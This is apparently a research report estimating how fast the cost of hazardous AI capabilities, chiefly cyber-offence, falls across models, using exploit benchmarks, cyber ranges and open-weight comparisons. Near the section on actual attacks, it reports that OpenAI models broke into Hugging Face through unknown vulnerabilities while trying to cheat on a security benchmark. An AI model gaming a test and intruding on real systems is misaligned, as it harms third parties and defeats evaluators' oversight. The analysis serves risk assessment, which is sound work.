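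The flattening may just mean that few answerable questions are left. It could also mean that the gains since 2024 came largely from better reasoning, which helps little with facts a model never learned. The results for gpt-oss-120b and Maverick fit the second explanation. gpt-oss-120b scores almost 8 points higher on general ability, but it is no better in biology and perhaps slightly worse in chemistry. It also has far fewer parameters (about 120 billion, against about 400 billion), so this is the result one would expect if rare knowledge depended on size. However, this is only one pair of models, and their chemistry scores each have a margin of error of about 4 points.

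In Amazon's tests, by contrast, a cheaper model does not seem to have lost any hazardous knowledge. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Nova 2.0 Lite, a newer model from a smaller tier, scored 82% in biology, the same as Nova Pro and within 2 points of Nova Premier, the largest of the three. It also scored above the baseline on tests of laboratory procedure, where a compressed model might have struggled.

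When a hazard score stays flat as general ability rises, its cost should be compared with the cost of the general level where the flat stretch begins. For example, if every model with a general score above about 133 gets 77% in chemistry, the comparison should be with a general score of about 133, which models first reached in September 2024, even when a 2026 model produces the chemistry result. Prices typically fall more slowly for older levels, so the price of getting 77% in chemistry should by now be falling at that slower rate.

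Specialisation can also make a model's hazard scores differ from what its general ability predicts. Meta's Code World Model, which was trained for programming, got 78.1% in biology, while three open-weight models that Meta considered similarly capable got between 83% and 86%. Developers can also deliberately lower hazard scores by removing hazardous material from the training data. A group that wanted a hazardous model could instead specialise it in hazardous subjects, and so could spend less than the general trend predicts.

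All of this evidence concerns knowledge tested with written questions. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that WMDP mostly measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a procedure, which tests of virology troubleshooting try to measure. Scores also depend on which written questions are used. *FUSE* (2026), a set of 3,773 questions on biology and chemistry, found that some models scored up to 16.8 points lower on a subset of 138 questions than on the full set, and concluded that general scientific skill overstates hazardous knowledge. The two largest drops it cites were 16.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and 14.8 for Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from 2026, so the drop is not clearly specific to cheap models.

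### One dimension or several

Newer and more varied benchmarks also provide evidence for a general ability, but weaker evidence than the older ones did. Epoch AI compared 17 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs that tested the same kind of skill and 0.68 for other pairs. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates will correlate highly for that reason alone.

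Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance, compared with the 70.8% that Ren and colleagues found on older tests. Even half may overstate how much a single ability explains, because Epoch filled in missing scores with those of similar models, which tends to make models look more alike than they are.

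A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents, for example operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Two models with the same general score may therefore differ a good deal in autonomous action, the hazard closest to those agent tasks. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, hence the paper's title. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, and only two of them, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, were small, so the component seems to separate companies more than sizes.

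Epoch offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. A deep ability may improve everything at once, or many unrelated abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Both would produce similar benchmark scores, but they have different consequences for cheap models. If the ability is deep, a cheap model that reaches a given general score should also gain the hazardous skills that go with it. If developers pay for each skill separately, a company making a small model for customer service or mathematics has no reason to pay for exploit-writing or virology, so the model's hazardous skills would lag behind its general score. Epoch considers the second component weak evidence for separate abilities.

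Tuning models to public benchmarks would produce a similar lag on private hazard tests. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more than other developers.

### Separate scores for each hazard

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* includes a cyber-offence index built with 34 additional security benchmarks. The method scales each domain's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so a similar rise in the two indices cannot show whether cyber-offence and general ability improve equally fast.

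The index can show sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. These leads don't show that either model is better at hacking than its general ability predicts, because a model may be ahead in everything. Testing that requires a general score for the same model, and Epoch has none for the early version of Mythos Preview. The benchmarks also mix single tasks with attacks on whole networks, and cheap models may compare quite differently on the two.

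*10 key insights*, from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, covers more hazards. It summarises a first round of monitoring from late 2025, which tested models from 15 developers for cyber-offence, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. Over the preceding year, the highest risk index rose by 31% for cyber-offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

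These percentages don't measure how fast capabilities grow, let alone how their cost changes, because the index also reflects safeguards. The very capable GPT and Claude families stayed low on it throughout. Ren and colleagues found that more able models were slightly less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), so safeguards don't simply improve with ability. Concordia's indicators for loss of control include honesty, which is different from the ability to act autonomously.

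The underlying test scores are more useful, and they show why growth on different tests is hard to compare. In one year the best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on WMDP's cyber questions, from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 25 to 40 on CyBench's hacking exercises. In log-odds, the scale on which the ECI formula is linear, these gains are 1.2, 2.2 and 0.7. All three tests are about cyber-offence, yet the largest gain is about three times the smallest. A threefold difference between cyber-offence and biology would therefore not show that one was advancing faster.

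Concordia's closest comparison to one by price is between open-weight and proprietary models. Apart from the very top models, the two groups had similar capability and safety scores, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. This would fit with cheaper models being weaker in biology, but not all open-weight models are cheap, many proprietary ones are small, and the summary does not compare models of equal general ability.

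No known study breaks down the correlation between hazardous and general ability by model size or price, so whether it holds for cheap models is largely untested. This is partly because small models are tested less consistently. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI's staff explained that they give priority to frontier models. The models needed for a direct test already exist. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.1 on the index, and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of a range released eleven months later, scores 146.3. If Nano did as well as o3 on the same private tests of hacking, biology and long tasks, and other such pairs gave the same result, that would be much stronger evidence that hazardous and general capabilities become cheaper at the same rate than any correlation across frontier models.

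## Cyber-offence tests repeated over successive models

The most direct way to find out whether a hazardous capability is getting cheaper is to give successive models the same test and either fix the budget or record the spending. Cyber-offence has more such results than any other hazard. Most come from AISI, the AI companies and the security firms that test models for them.

### AISI's tasks and the fixed token budget

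AISI uses two kinds of cyber test. In its narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. They test separate skills, such as web security and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long sequence of steps. AISI has many narrow tasks but only a few ranges, so it calculates time horizons from the narrow tasks alone.

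To calculate time horizons, AISI needs to know how long each task takes a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. With the usual budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI revised its estimate of the horizon's doubling time to 4.7 months, from 8 months in November 2025. Both estimates are based on few models, so some of the apparent acceleration could be noise, but leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI considers it unclear whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

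If doubling the tokens doubles the horizon, the tokens needed for a given task fall by a factor of 2.8 a year under the older doubling time and 5.9 under the newer one. If the horizon instead grows as the number of tokens to the power of 0.76, as Lyptus's results imply, the factors are 3.9 and 10.

The fixed token budget makes successive models comparable, but the price of those tokens can vary. AISI also runs the models with simple agent software, so the trend leaves out any improvement in the programs that an attacker might build around a model.

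Up to February 2026, cyber-offence does not seem to have advanced faster than ordinary software work. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The newest models may have changed this comparison, but AISI's tasks are too short to measure any change.

The longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. If success never drops to 80%, the data give at best a lower limit for the horizon, and with so few tasks even that limit is uncertain. If the six were a random sample of long cyber tasks, a model that fails 39% of such tasks would still have a one in twenty chance of completing all six.

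GPT-5.5 completed five of the six long tasks every time. It failed the sixth under the token limit but completed it on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Both models could do that task, but GPT-5.5 needed more than 2.5 million tokens and Mythos Preview needed fewer, which is a small piece of evidence about cost. With no limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate horizons. For the newest models, the test therefore mostly measures how efficiently they use tokens.

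### Cyber ranges and long attacks

On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the budget for a narrow task, and expects that a larger budget would improve performance further. Its first two ranges simulate small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. This version was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

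If an attempt cost the same with either model, a completed attack on The Last Ones would cost twice as much with GPT-5.5 as with Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 would need twice as many attempts. A small difference in reliability at each step could explain this gap. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model could never recover from a mistake, a 96.3% success rate per step would lead to a completed attack 30% of the time, and a 98.4% success rate would lead to one 60% of the time.

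The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested earlier did worse, so the gain came between versions of the same model, not from a new release. A cost series that dates every result to a model's release would put this gain too early.

### What a simulated theft costs in tokens

SCONE-bench, a test of stealing from smart contracts, provides the closest thing to a cost series for one kind of attack. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, collected 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets an hour to find the flaw in a contract and take its money on a simulated copy of the blockchain. The agent succeeds if its balance rises by at least a set amount.

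Together, the ten models tested exploited 207 of the 405 contracts. The models' training data may have included accounts of the older thefts, so the results are more reliable for the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after that data ended. The best models exploited 19 of them.

Xiao and colleagues counted the tokens that four generations of Claude models used in successful exploit attempts. The median fell by 70.2% in about six months. An attacker could therefore get 3.4 times as many successful exploits from the same number of tokens, an increase that would reach 11-fold over a year if the pace continues. Two other figures in the article seem to describe the same trend but give lower rates.

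| Fall in tokens per successful exploit | Period | Annual decline factor |
|---|---|---|
| 70.2% | Six months | 11x |
| 65.8%, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | Six months | 8.5x |
| 22%, repeated | Two months | 4.4x |

The last row is probably a mistake in averaging. Four generations span three steps, and 65.8% divided by three is 22%. That measures each step's fall against what Opus 4 used, whereas a compound rate measures it against the previous model, which gives about 30% a step. A 30% fall every two months again gives an annual factor of 8.5x. The difference between 65.8% and 70.2% is harder to explain, but it matters less.

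Anthropic's list prices also fell, from $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4 to $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5. Both prices fell to a third, so the mix of input and output hardly affects the result. Together with the 65.8% fall in tokens used, this cut the cost of a successful exploit to about 11% of its earlier level (0.342 / 3). That is a ninefold fall in six months, equivalent to 77x a year.

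This is almost exactly the 75x a year that Roodman and Bye found for general scores that models had only just reached, which are the right comparison for exploits that models had only just learned to carry out. The close match is partly luck. Anthropic cut its price once, and annualising a six-month change assumes a second threefold cut in the next six months. With only one such cut a year, the rate would be about 26x. Roodman and Bye also track the cheapest model from any company, while these figures follow one expensive product line. Xiao and colleagues based their estimate of the cost of finding new flaws on GPT-5's results because GPT-5 was cheaper to run.

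The figures also leave out failed attempts. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is c / p. Newer models succeed more often, so this expected cost probably fell faster than the cost of successful runs alone. Consistent with this, allowing several attempts at each contract improved results less for the newest models than it had for models a year earlier.

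When nobody knows which targets are vulnerable, most of the cost comes from failed runs. Xiao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. A GPT-5 run cost $1.22 on average, so running it once on every contract cost $3,476. This search found two exploitable contracts, which works out to $1,738 each. Their average revenue was $1,847, leaving a profit of $109 per exploitable contract when only model costs are counted.

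An attacker who could discard half of the sound contracts in advance would halve the cost per find without a better model. A more skilled agent could also lower the cost by finding flaws that this one may have missed in other contracts. If each run cost one-thirteenth as much and the agent found twice as many flaws, each find would cost one twenty-sixth as much. Competition raises the cost per find, because fewer flaws remain for each person to find as more people search. Within four days of the search, a real attacker had independently drained about $1,000 from one of the two contracts, and someone else rescued the money in the other.

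### Why stolen revenue does not measure cost

The best-known result from SCONE-bench is that the amount of money models could steal doubled every 1.3 months over a year, a growth rate of 600x a year. This figure is a poor measure of cost because it is the total a model steals across all the contracts, with up to eight attempts at each, without subtracting the cost of those attempts.

The total also depends on how much money a few contracts held. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the value. Revenue rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Without those two contracts, it would have ended at around $370,000, a 74-fold rise if neither contributed to the starting figure. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a contract's complexity and the revenue from exploiting it, so higher revenue does not necessarily mean that a model completed harder exploits.

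Some of the growth does reflect skill. From one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 searched more thoroughly for other places with the same flaw. That skill increased what the attack yielded, but the cost of carrying it out could have stayed the same.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 12 exploits from 2026. Mythos Preview took $35 million and was the only model to exploit all 12. Revenue had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, equivalent to growth of more than 100,000x a year. No cost falls that fast, and revenue on this test cannot keep growing at that rate either, because once a model has exploited every contract, it can only raise the total by taking more from each.

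### Sudden gains on harder tests

Two academic benchmarks from 2026 show how abruptly models can improve at developing exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw. ExploitBench has 41 patched bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets, from triggering a bug to taking full control of the program. ExploitGym covers 898 patched vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel.

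Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached the top level of ExploitBench on 21 of the 41 bugs. No other model reached that level on any bug with the standard set-up, though one did on 2 bugs with its developer's own agent software. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 had 15 successes and Mythos Preview had 157, although the models came out about two months apart.

Neither result gives a price. ExploitBench limits turns to 300 and ExploitGym limits time to two hours, but the cost of a turn or an hour varies by model. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview would be cheaper per success if a run with it cost less than about 10.5 times as much as a run with Opus 4.6 (157 successes against 15). Opus 4.6 apparently couldn't do most of the tasks counted in that ratio, and it may well have been cheaper on the few it could do.

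By September, ExploitBench was no longer useful for testing the best models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen material about the benchmark's bugs in training, so it built a similar test from 20 serious V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer bugs may also be harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole gap.

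This is a general problem for measuring costs over time. If evaluators keep using the same public bugs, newer models may solve them cheaply because the answers were in their training data. If evaluators replace the bugs, the difficulty changes and the costs are no longer comparable. Comparing two models on the same recent bugs avoids both problems. OpenAI did this on its rebuilt test and found that Astra took control of the program much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far fewer tokens.

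The security firm Irregular compared the same two models on its own tests. The largest, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper if both models' tokens cost the same, but gives no dollar amount. With equal prices, the comparison depends only on how many tokens each model used. If Astra's tokens cost more, the saving would be smaller and could disappear.

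| Irregular's tests, success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

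Sol did about equally well on challenges Irregular had predicted would be easy and those it had predicted would be hard, so people's judgement of difficulty was a poor guide to which attacks would become cheap first.

In the row on evading detection, the score barely moved between the two models, while most of the others rose. The success rate therefore does not show that this skill became cheaper. Costs may fall at different rates for different cyber-offence skills, and an attacker who has to get past a watchful defender might save less with the new model than one who attacks an unguarded system.

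### When an impossible attack becomes cheap

AISI's December 2026 result is the clearest case of a jump. AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber agency. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the range as a company network whose design had passed a security review and that had no deliberately planted way in. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

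Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra over 11 completed runs. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the medians were $168 and 15.4 hours over 12 runs, and the fastest run cost $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so a correctly configured range might have cost more to break into.

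The median cost fell 2.6-fold between two models released about two and a half months apart. Extended over a year, that would be about 90x, again close to the general rate for newly reached scores. But an annual rate based on ten weeks is extremely sensitive to small errors. A true ratio of 2 between the models would give 28x a year, and a ratio of 3 would give almost 200x. With about a dozen runs per model and such a wide range of costs, the data can't rule out either.

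There is no rate of cost decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra because Sol never succeeded, so its cost per success (c / p, with p at zero) is infinite or at least unknown.

Failed attempts set a minimum for the earlier cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that Sol had failed ten times at $400 an attempt. If its true success rate were above 26%, ten failures in a row would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so one success would probably have cost at least $400 / 0.26, or about $1,500. GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 would then be at least a ninefold improvement. The real improvement could be much greater, and if Sol lacked some necessary skill, no number of attempts would have been enough.

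Partial scores avoid some of this difficulty. For The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of completed steps against the tokens used, which allows a comparison of how many tokens different models need to get halfway. This comparison can include models that never finish the attack. However, later steps may be harder than earlier ones, and an attacker may gain nothing from completing only half of the attack.

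Another approach is to include the cost of human attackers. Skilled people could break into networks before any model could, so the cost was never infinite. If a specialist needed 100 hours to complete a range at $120 an hour, an attack would cost $12,000 until the first model managed it for $429, an immediate 28-fold drop. The size of that drop depends on wages and on how long people take, and it does not show how fast the cost will fall afterwards.

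The fairest way to compare cyber-offence with general benchmarks is to measure price declines from the first success. Epoch AI's price study also does this, since a score has no price until some model reaches it. By this method, the limited evidence from SCONE-bench and Zero Energy fits the general rate for newly reached performance levels. It doesn't show that cyber-offence is getting cheaper faster than other new abilities.

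The initial price of an attack may still matter more for security than how fast it falls afterwards. Almost any criminal who can use the model can afford an attack that costs $429. If the cost fell another 13-fold, to $33, few more attackers could afford it, although existing ones could try many more targets. At these prices, access depends mainly on safeguards and on who is allowed to use the model. A training threshold might still cover every model with this ability, however little the attack costs to run.

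### Disclosed vulnerabilities and actual attacks

If finding software flaws has become much cheaper, people should be finding more of them. Epoch AI counts the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. The total was about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July, five times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

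These counts change as organisations revise them. In July, Bogaart and colleagues put the June total at more than 3.5 times the earlier record. Revisions then raised the earlier record from about 440 to 490, lowering the ratio to a little over 3. Revisions of this size are far too small to explain the increase.

Organisations also put much more effort into looking for bugs, so a fivefold rise in disclosures does not mean that the cost of finding a bug fell fivefold. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave selected partners early access to their models so that the partners could repair important software. Epoch AI (2026) notes that partners were already using Mythos Preview before it was announced, which may have raised the previous month's count too. Public figures also lag behind discoveries. By late May, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had helped to identify more than ten thousand serious bugs,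 many times the number disclosed in any month.

These results come mainly from defensive work. Each repair removes a way to attack every machine whose owner installs it. Finding flaws more cheaply could therefore make software safer, at least if defenders search first and users update quickly.

Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compares polls that Epoch AI and Ipsos ran in June and September 2026 and finds no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls would probably miss a small rise, as well as attacks on companies whose customers never noticed. They were also only three months apart, though both followed the jump in exploit-writing ability that Mythos Preview showed in April.

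Published reports of attacks involving AI have increased. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists attacks in which the attackers are said or credibly suspected to have used AI. There were 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. That pace would give about 200 for 2026, 2.5 times as many as in 2025. Reports in which the AI did some of the attacking itself rose faster, from 13 in 2025 to 79 so far in 2026. The list includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote about, so greater attention to AI could account for much of the growth. Its compilers consider AI use confirmed in only about half of all cases since 2023.

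Even if all of that growth were real, attacks would have increased much more slowly than test costs fell, perhaps because the price of running a model seldom stopped attackers. Most attackers could not use the tested models with the safeguards switched off, and they still had to find worthwhile targets, avoid detection and turn access into money.

Tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. In July 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The stronger model may have done the hardest parts, but Sol, which never completed Zero Energy, still took part in a real intrusion.

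## Cheap and open-weight models on the same cyber tasks

Running an expensive closed model and a cheap open-weight one on the same attacks tests whether cheap models gain hacking ability as quickly as they gain general ability. Open-weight models also matter because developers can't monitor how people use downloaded copies or cut off their access.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with frontier models on the same cyber tasks. AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks to include results from older models. Eighteen of the 70 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight need a specialist with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

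At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

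The pairings stayed the same when AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, so the token limit does not explain the result. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

### What the same tasks cost

AISI also compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. The last column of this table is an estimate of how far prices would have fallen over the same gap if they fell 75x per year, the rate Roodman and Bye found for newly reached benchmark scores.

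| Older and newer model | Gap | Cost per task | Fall in cost | Fall per year | Fall over the gap at the general rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | $15.17, $6.12 | 2.5x | 15x | 4.2x |
| Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | $12.50, $0.28 | 45x | 9,000x | 6.0x |

Cyber-offence appears to get cheaper more slowly than new general abilities in one pair, and much faster in the other. Neither pair can establish a rate, because annualising such a short gap magnifies any error in the dates. If DeepSeek V4-Pro were four months behind its match, the annual figure would be about 89,000x, but if it were six months behind, the figure would be about 2,000x.

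The pairing is also approximate. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out.

Most of the difference in cost comes from the price per token. A range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, making GLM-5.2 1.8 times cheaper and DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times cheaper. If the mix of input and output tokens was similar on the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 solved them with about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro would have needed about 60% more than Opus 4.5, which reduced its saving on those tasks to 45-fold.

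AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, where the real cost may differ. The starting price, which is that of Opus 4.6, may also be too high. GPT-5.3-Codex came out the same day and performed about as well, and a cost series should start from the cheaper of the two. If GPT-5.3-Codex cost half as much per task, GLM-5.2 reduced the lowest price by only a fifth.

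The comparison also covers only tasks that were easy for both models. If Opus 4.6 succeeded at a harder task three times in five and GLM-5.2 once in five, and each model's cost per attempt stayed the same, a success would cost $25 with Opus 4.6 and $31 with GLM-5.2. Using GLM-5.2 would then no longer save money.

### Longer attacks and Kimi K3

The lag was longer on full attacks than on narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, so it was not generally worse at attacking networks.

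AISI suggests that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for one particular step or because it cannot plan and act over such a long task. Better training could quickly remove a lag caused by a missing skill, but a planning problem would probably make open-weight models lag on every long attack, and perhaps on other autonomous tasks too.

The difference between four and seven months is also imprecise. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months apart, so the measured lag changes by that much depending on which one a model matches. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few of them.

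AISI had planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Instead, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a narrower assessment, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. By late October, AISI had not listed a fuller test.

According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a multi-step attack. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The first model to complete it, Mythos Preview, dates from April, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. By this measure, the lag was only about three months.

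Kimi K3's single success is weak evidence about cost, though. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, so an attempt with Kimi K3 would have to cost one-sixth or one-seventh as much for a completed attack to cost the same. One success in ten attempts is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people who want to use it will have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts it.

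### Lags on general benchmarks

The open-weight lag on cyber tasks is informative mainly in comparison with the general lag. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found an average general lag of three months in October 2025 and later found four months for the period since January 2026, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as a slight widening. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank over roughly the same period, so the two lags seem to have moved closer together, though the cyber lag is perhaps still a month or two longer.

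However, other general measures give longer lags. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate the general lag at 4 to 8 months in late 2025, close to the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for cyber tasks.

GLM-5.2 can be compared more directly because several groups tested it on both general and cyber abilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared it with closed models on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and CAISI ran its own general and cyber tests. The row for Epoch AI's index uses GLM-5.2's score of 152.0, which Gemini 3 Pro had already exceeded in November 2025.

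| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General: Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| General: CAISI | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| General: Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro or earlier | about 7 months or more |
| Cyber: AISI's narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber: CAISI | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Cyber: AISI's ranges | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

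The general and cyber lags cover almost the same range, and they depend more on which test is used than on whether it measures general or cyber ability. CAISI's results are the most useful because one organisation measured both lags, and by its tests GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber-offence than in general ability. The Epoch figure is the least certain. The best score on that index rises by about 14 points a year, so a three-point error, which is well within the published intervals for similar models, would change the lag by more than two and a half months.

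Later results suggest a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index to compare closed models with GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August. The longer lag may reflect the jump in performance that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its own result whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

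A constant extra lag, like a constant shortfall in general ability, would raise the cost of cyber-offence but wouldn't change how fast it falls unless the lag grew or shrank. If the cost falls 75x a year, two extra months of lag would roughly double it at any given date. At the midpoints of AISI's ranges, the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 in about a year. Open-weight models therefore covered 14.5 months of frontier progress in about 12 months, roughly 20% faster than the frontier moved. This could easily be a temporary catch-up.

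### The dispute over Mythos Preview

A dispute in April 2026 involved much cheaper models than these. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit software flaws, and had published examples of flaws the model had found. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing such flaws, argued that small models could do much of the same work. AISLE has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the software around the model, which can use any company's models.

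Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* gave eight cheaper models the function containing the best-known of these flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system, and asked each to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied much more on a subtler flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Only one of the eight models worked out the whole problem, and another worked out most of it.

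Price and size were poor predictors of which models did well. In a third test, on a short program that looked unsafe but was not, a model with 3.6 billion active parameters gave the right answer while several much more expensive ones got it wrong. The model that had solved the OpenBSD problem also failed this test.

#### False alarms

A reader then gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the check with more models, running six of them three times on each version. Those six found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the unrepaired code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. One commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* called this terrible specificity.

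At these rates, a report from such a model is almost useless on its own. The model reports a flaw every time in flawed code and two-thirds of the time in repaired code, so a report raises the odds of a real flaw by a factor of only 1.5. If one function in a thousand has a flaw, someone checking every report would find more than 600 false alarms for each real flaw. The false-alarm rate may be lower for ordinary functions, because repaired code closely resembles the flawed original. GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs, but only three were on repaired code, and three correct answers are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

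#### Searching without hints

Critics also objected that Fort had given the models the right piece of code, sometimes with hints about what to look for. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much this mattered by giving models the whole file containing each of two flaws and asking them to find a vulnerability. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, tested three leading closed models and two that it classed as open-source, with eight attempts per model on each file. A model named the right function as its main finding in only three of the 80 runs, and no model fully described either flaw.

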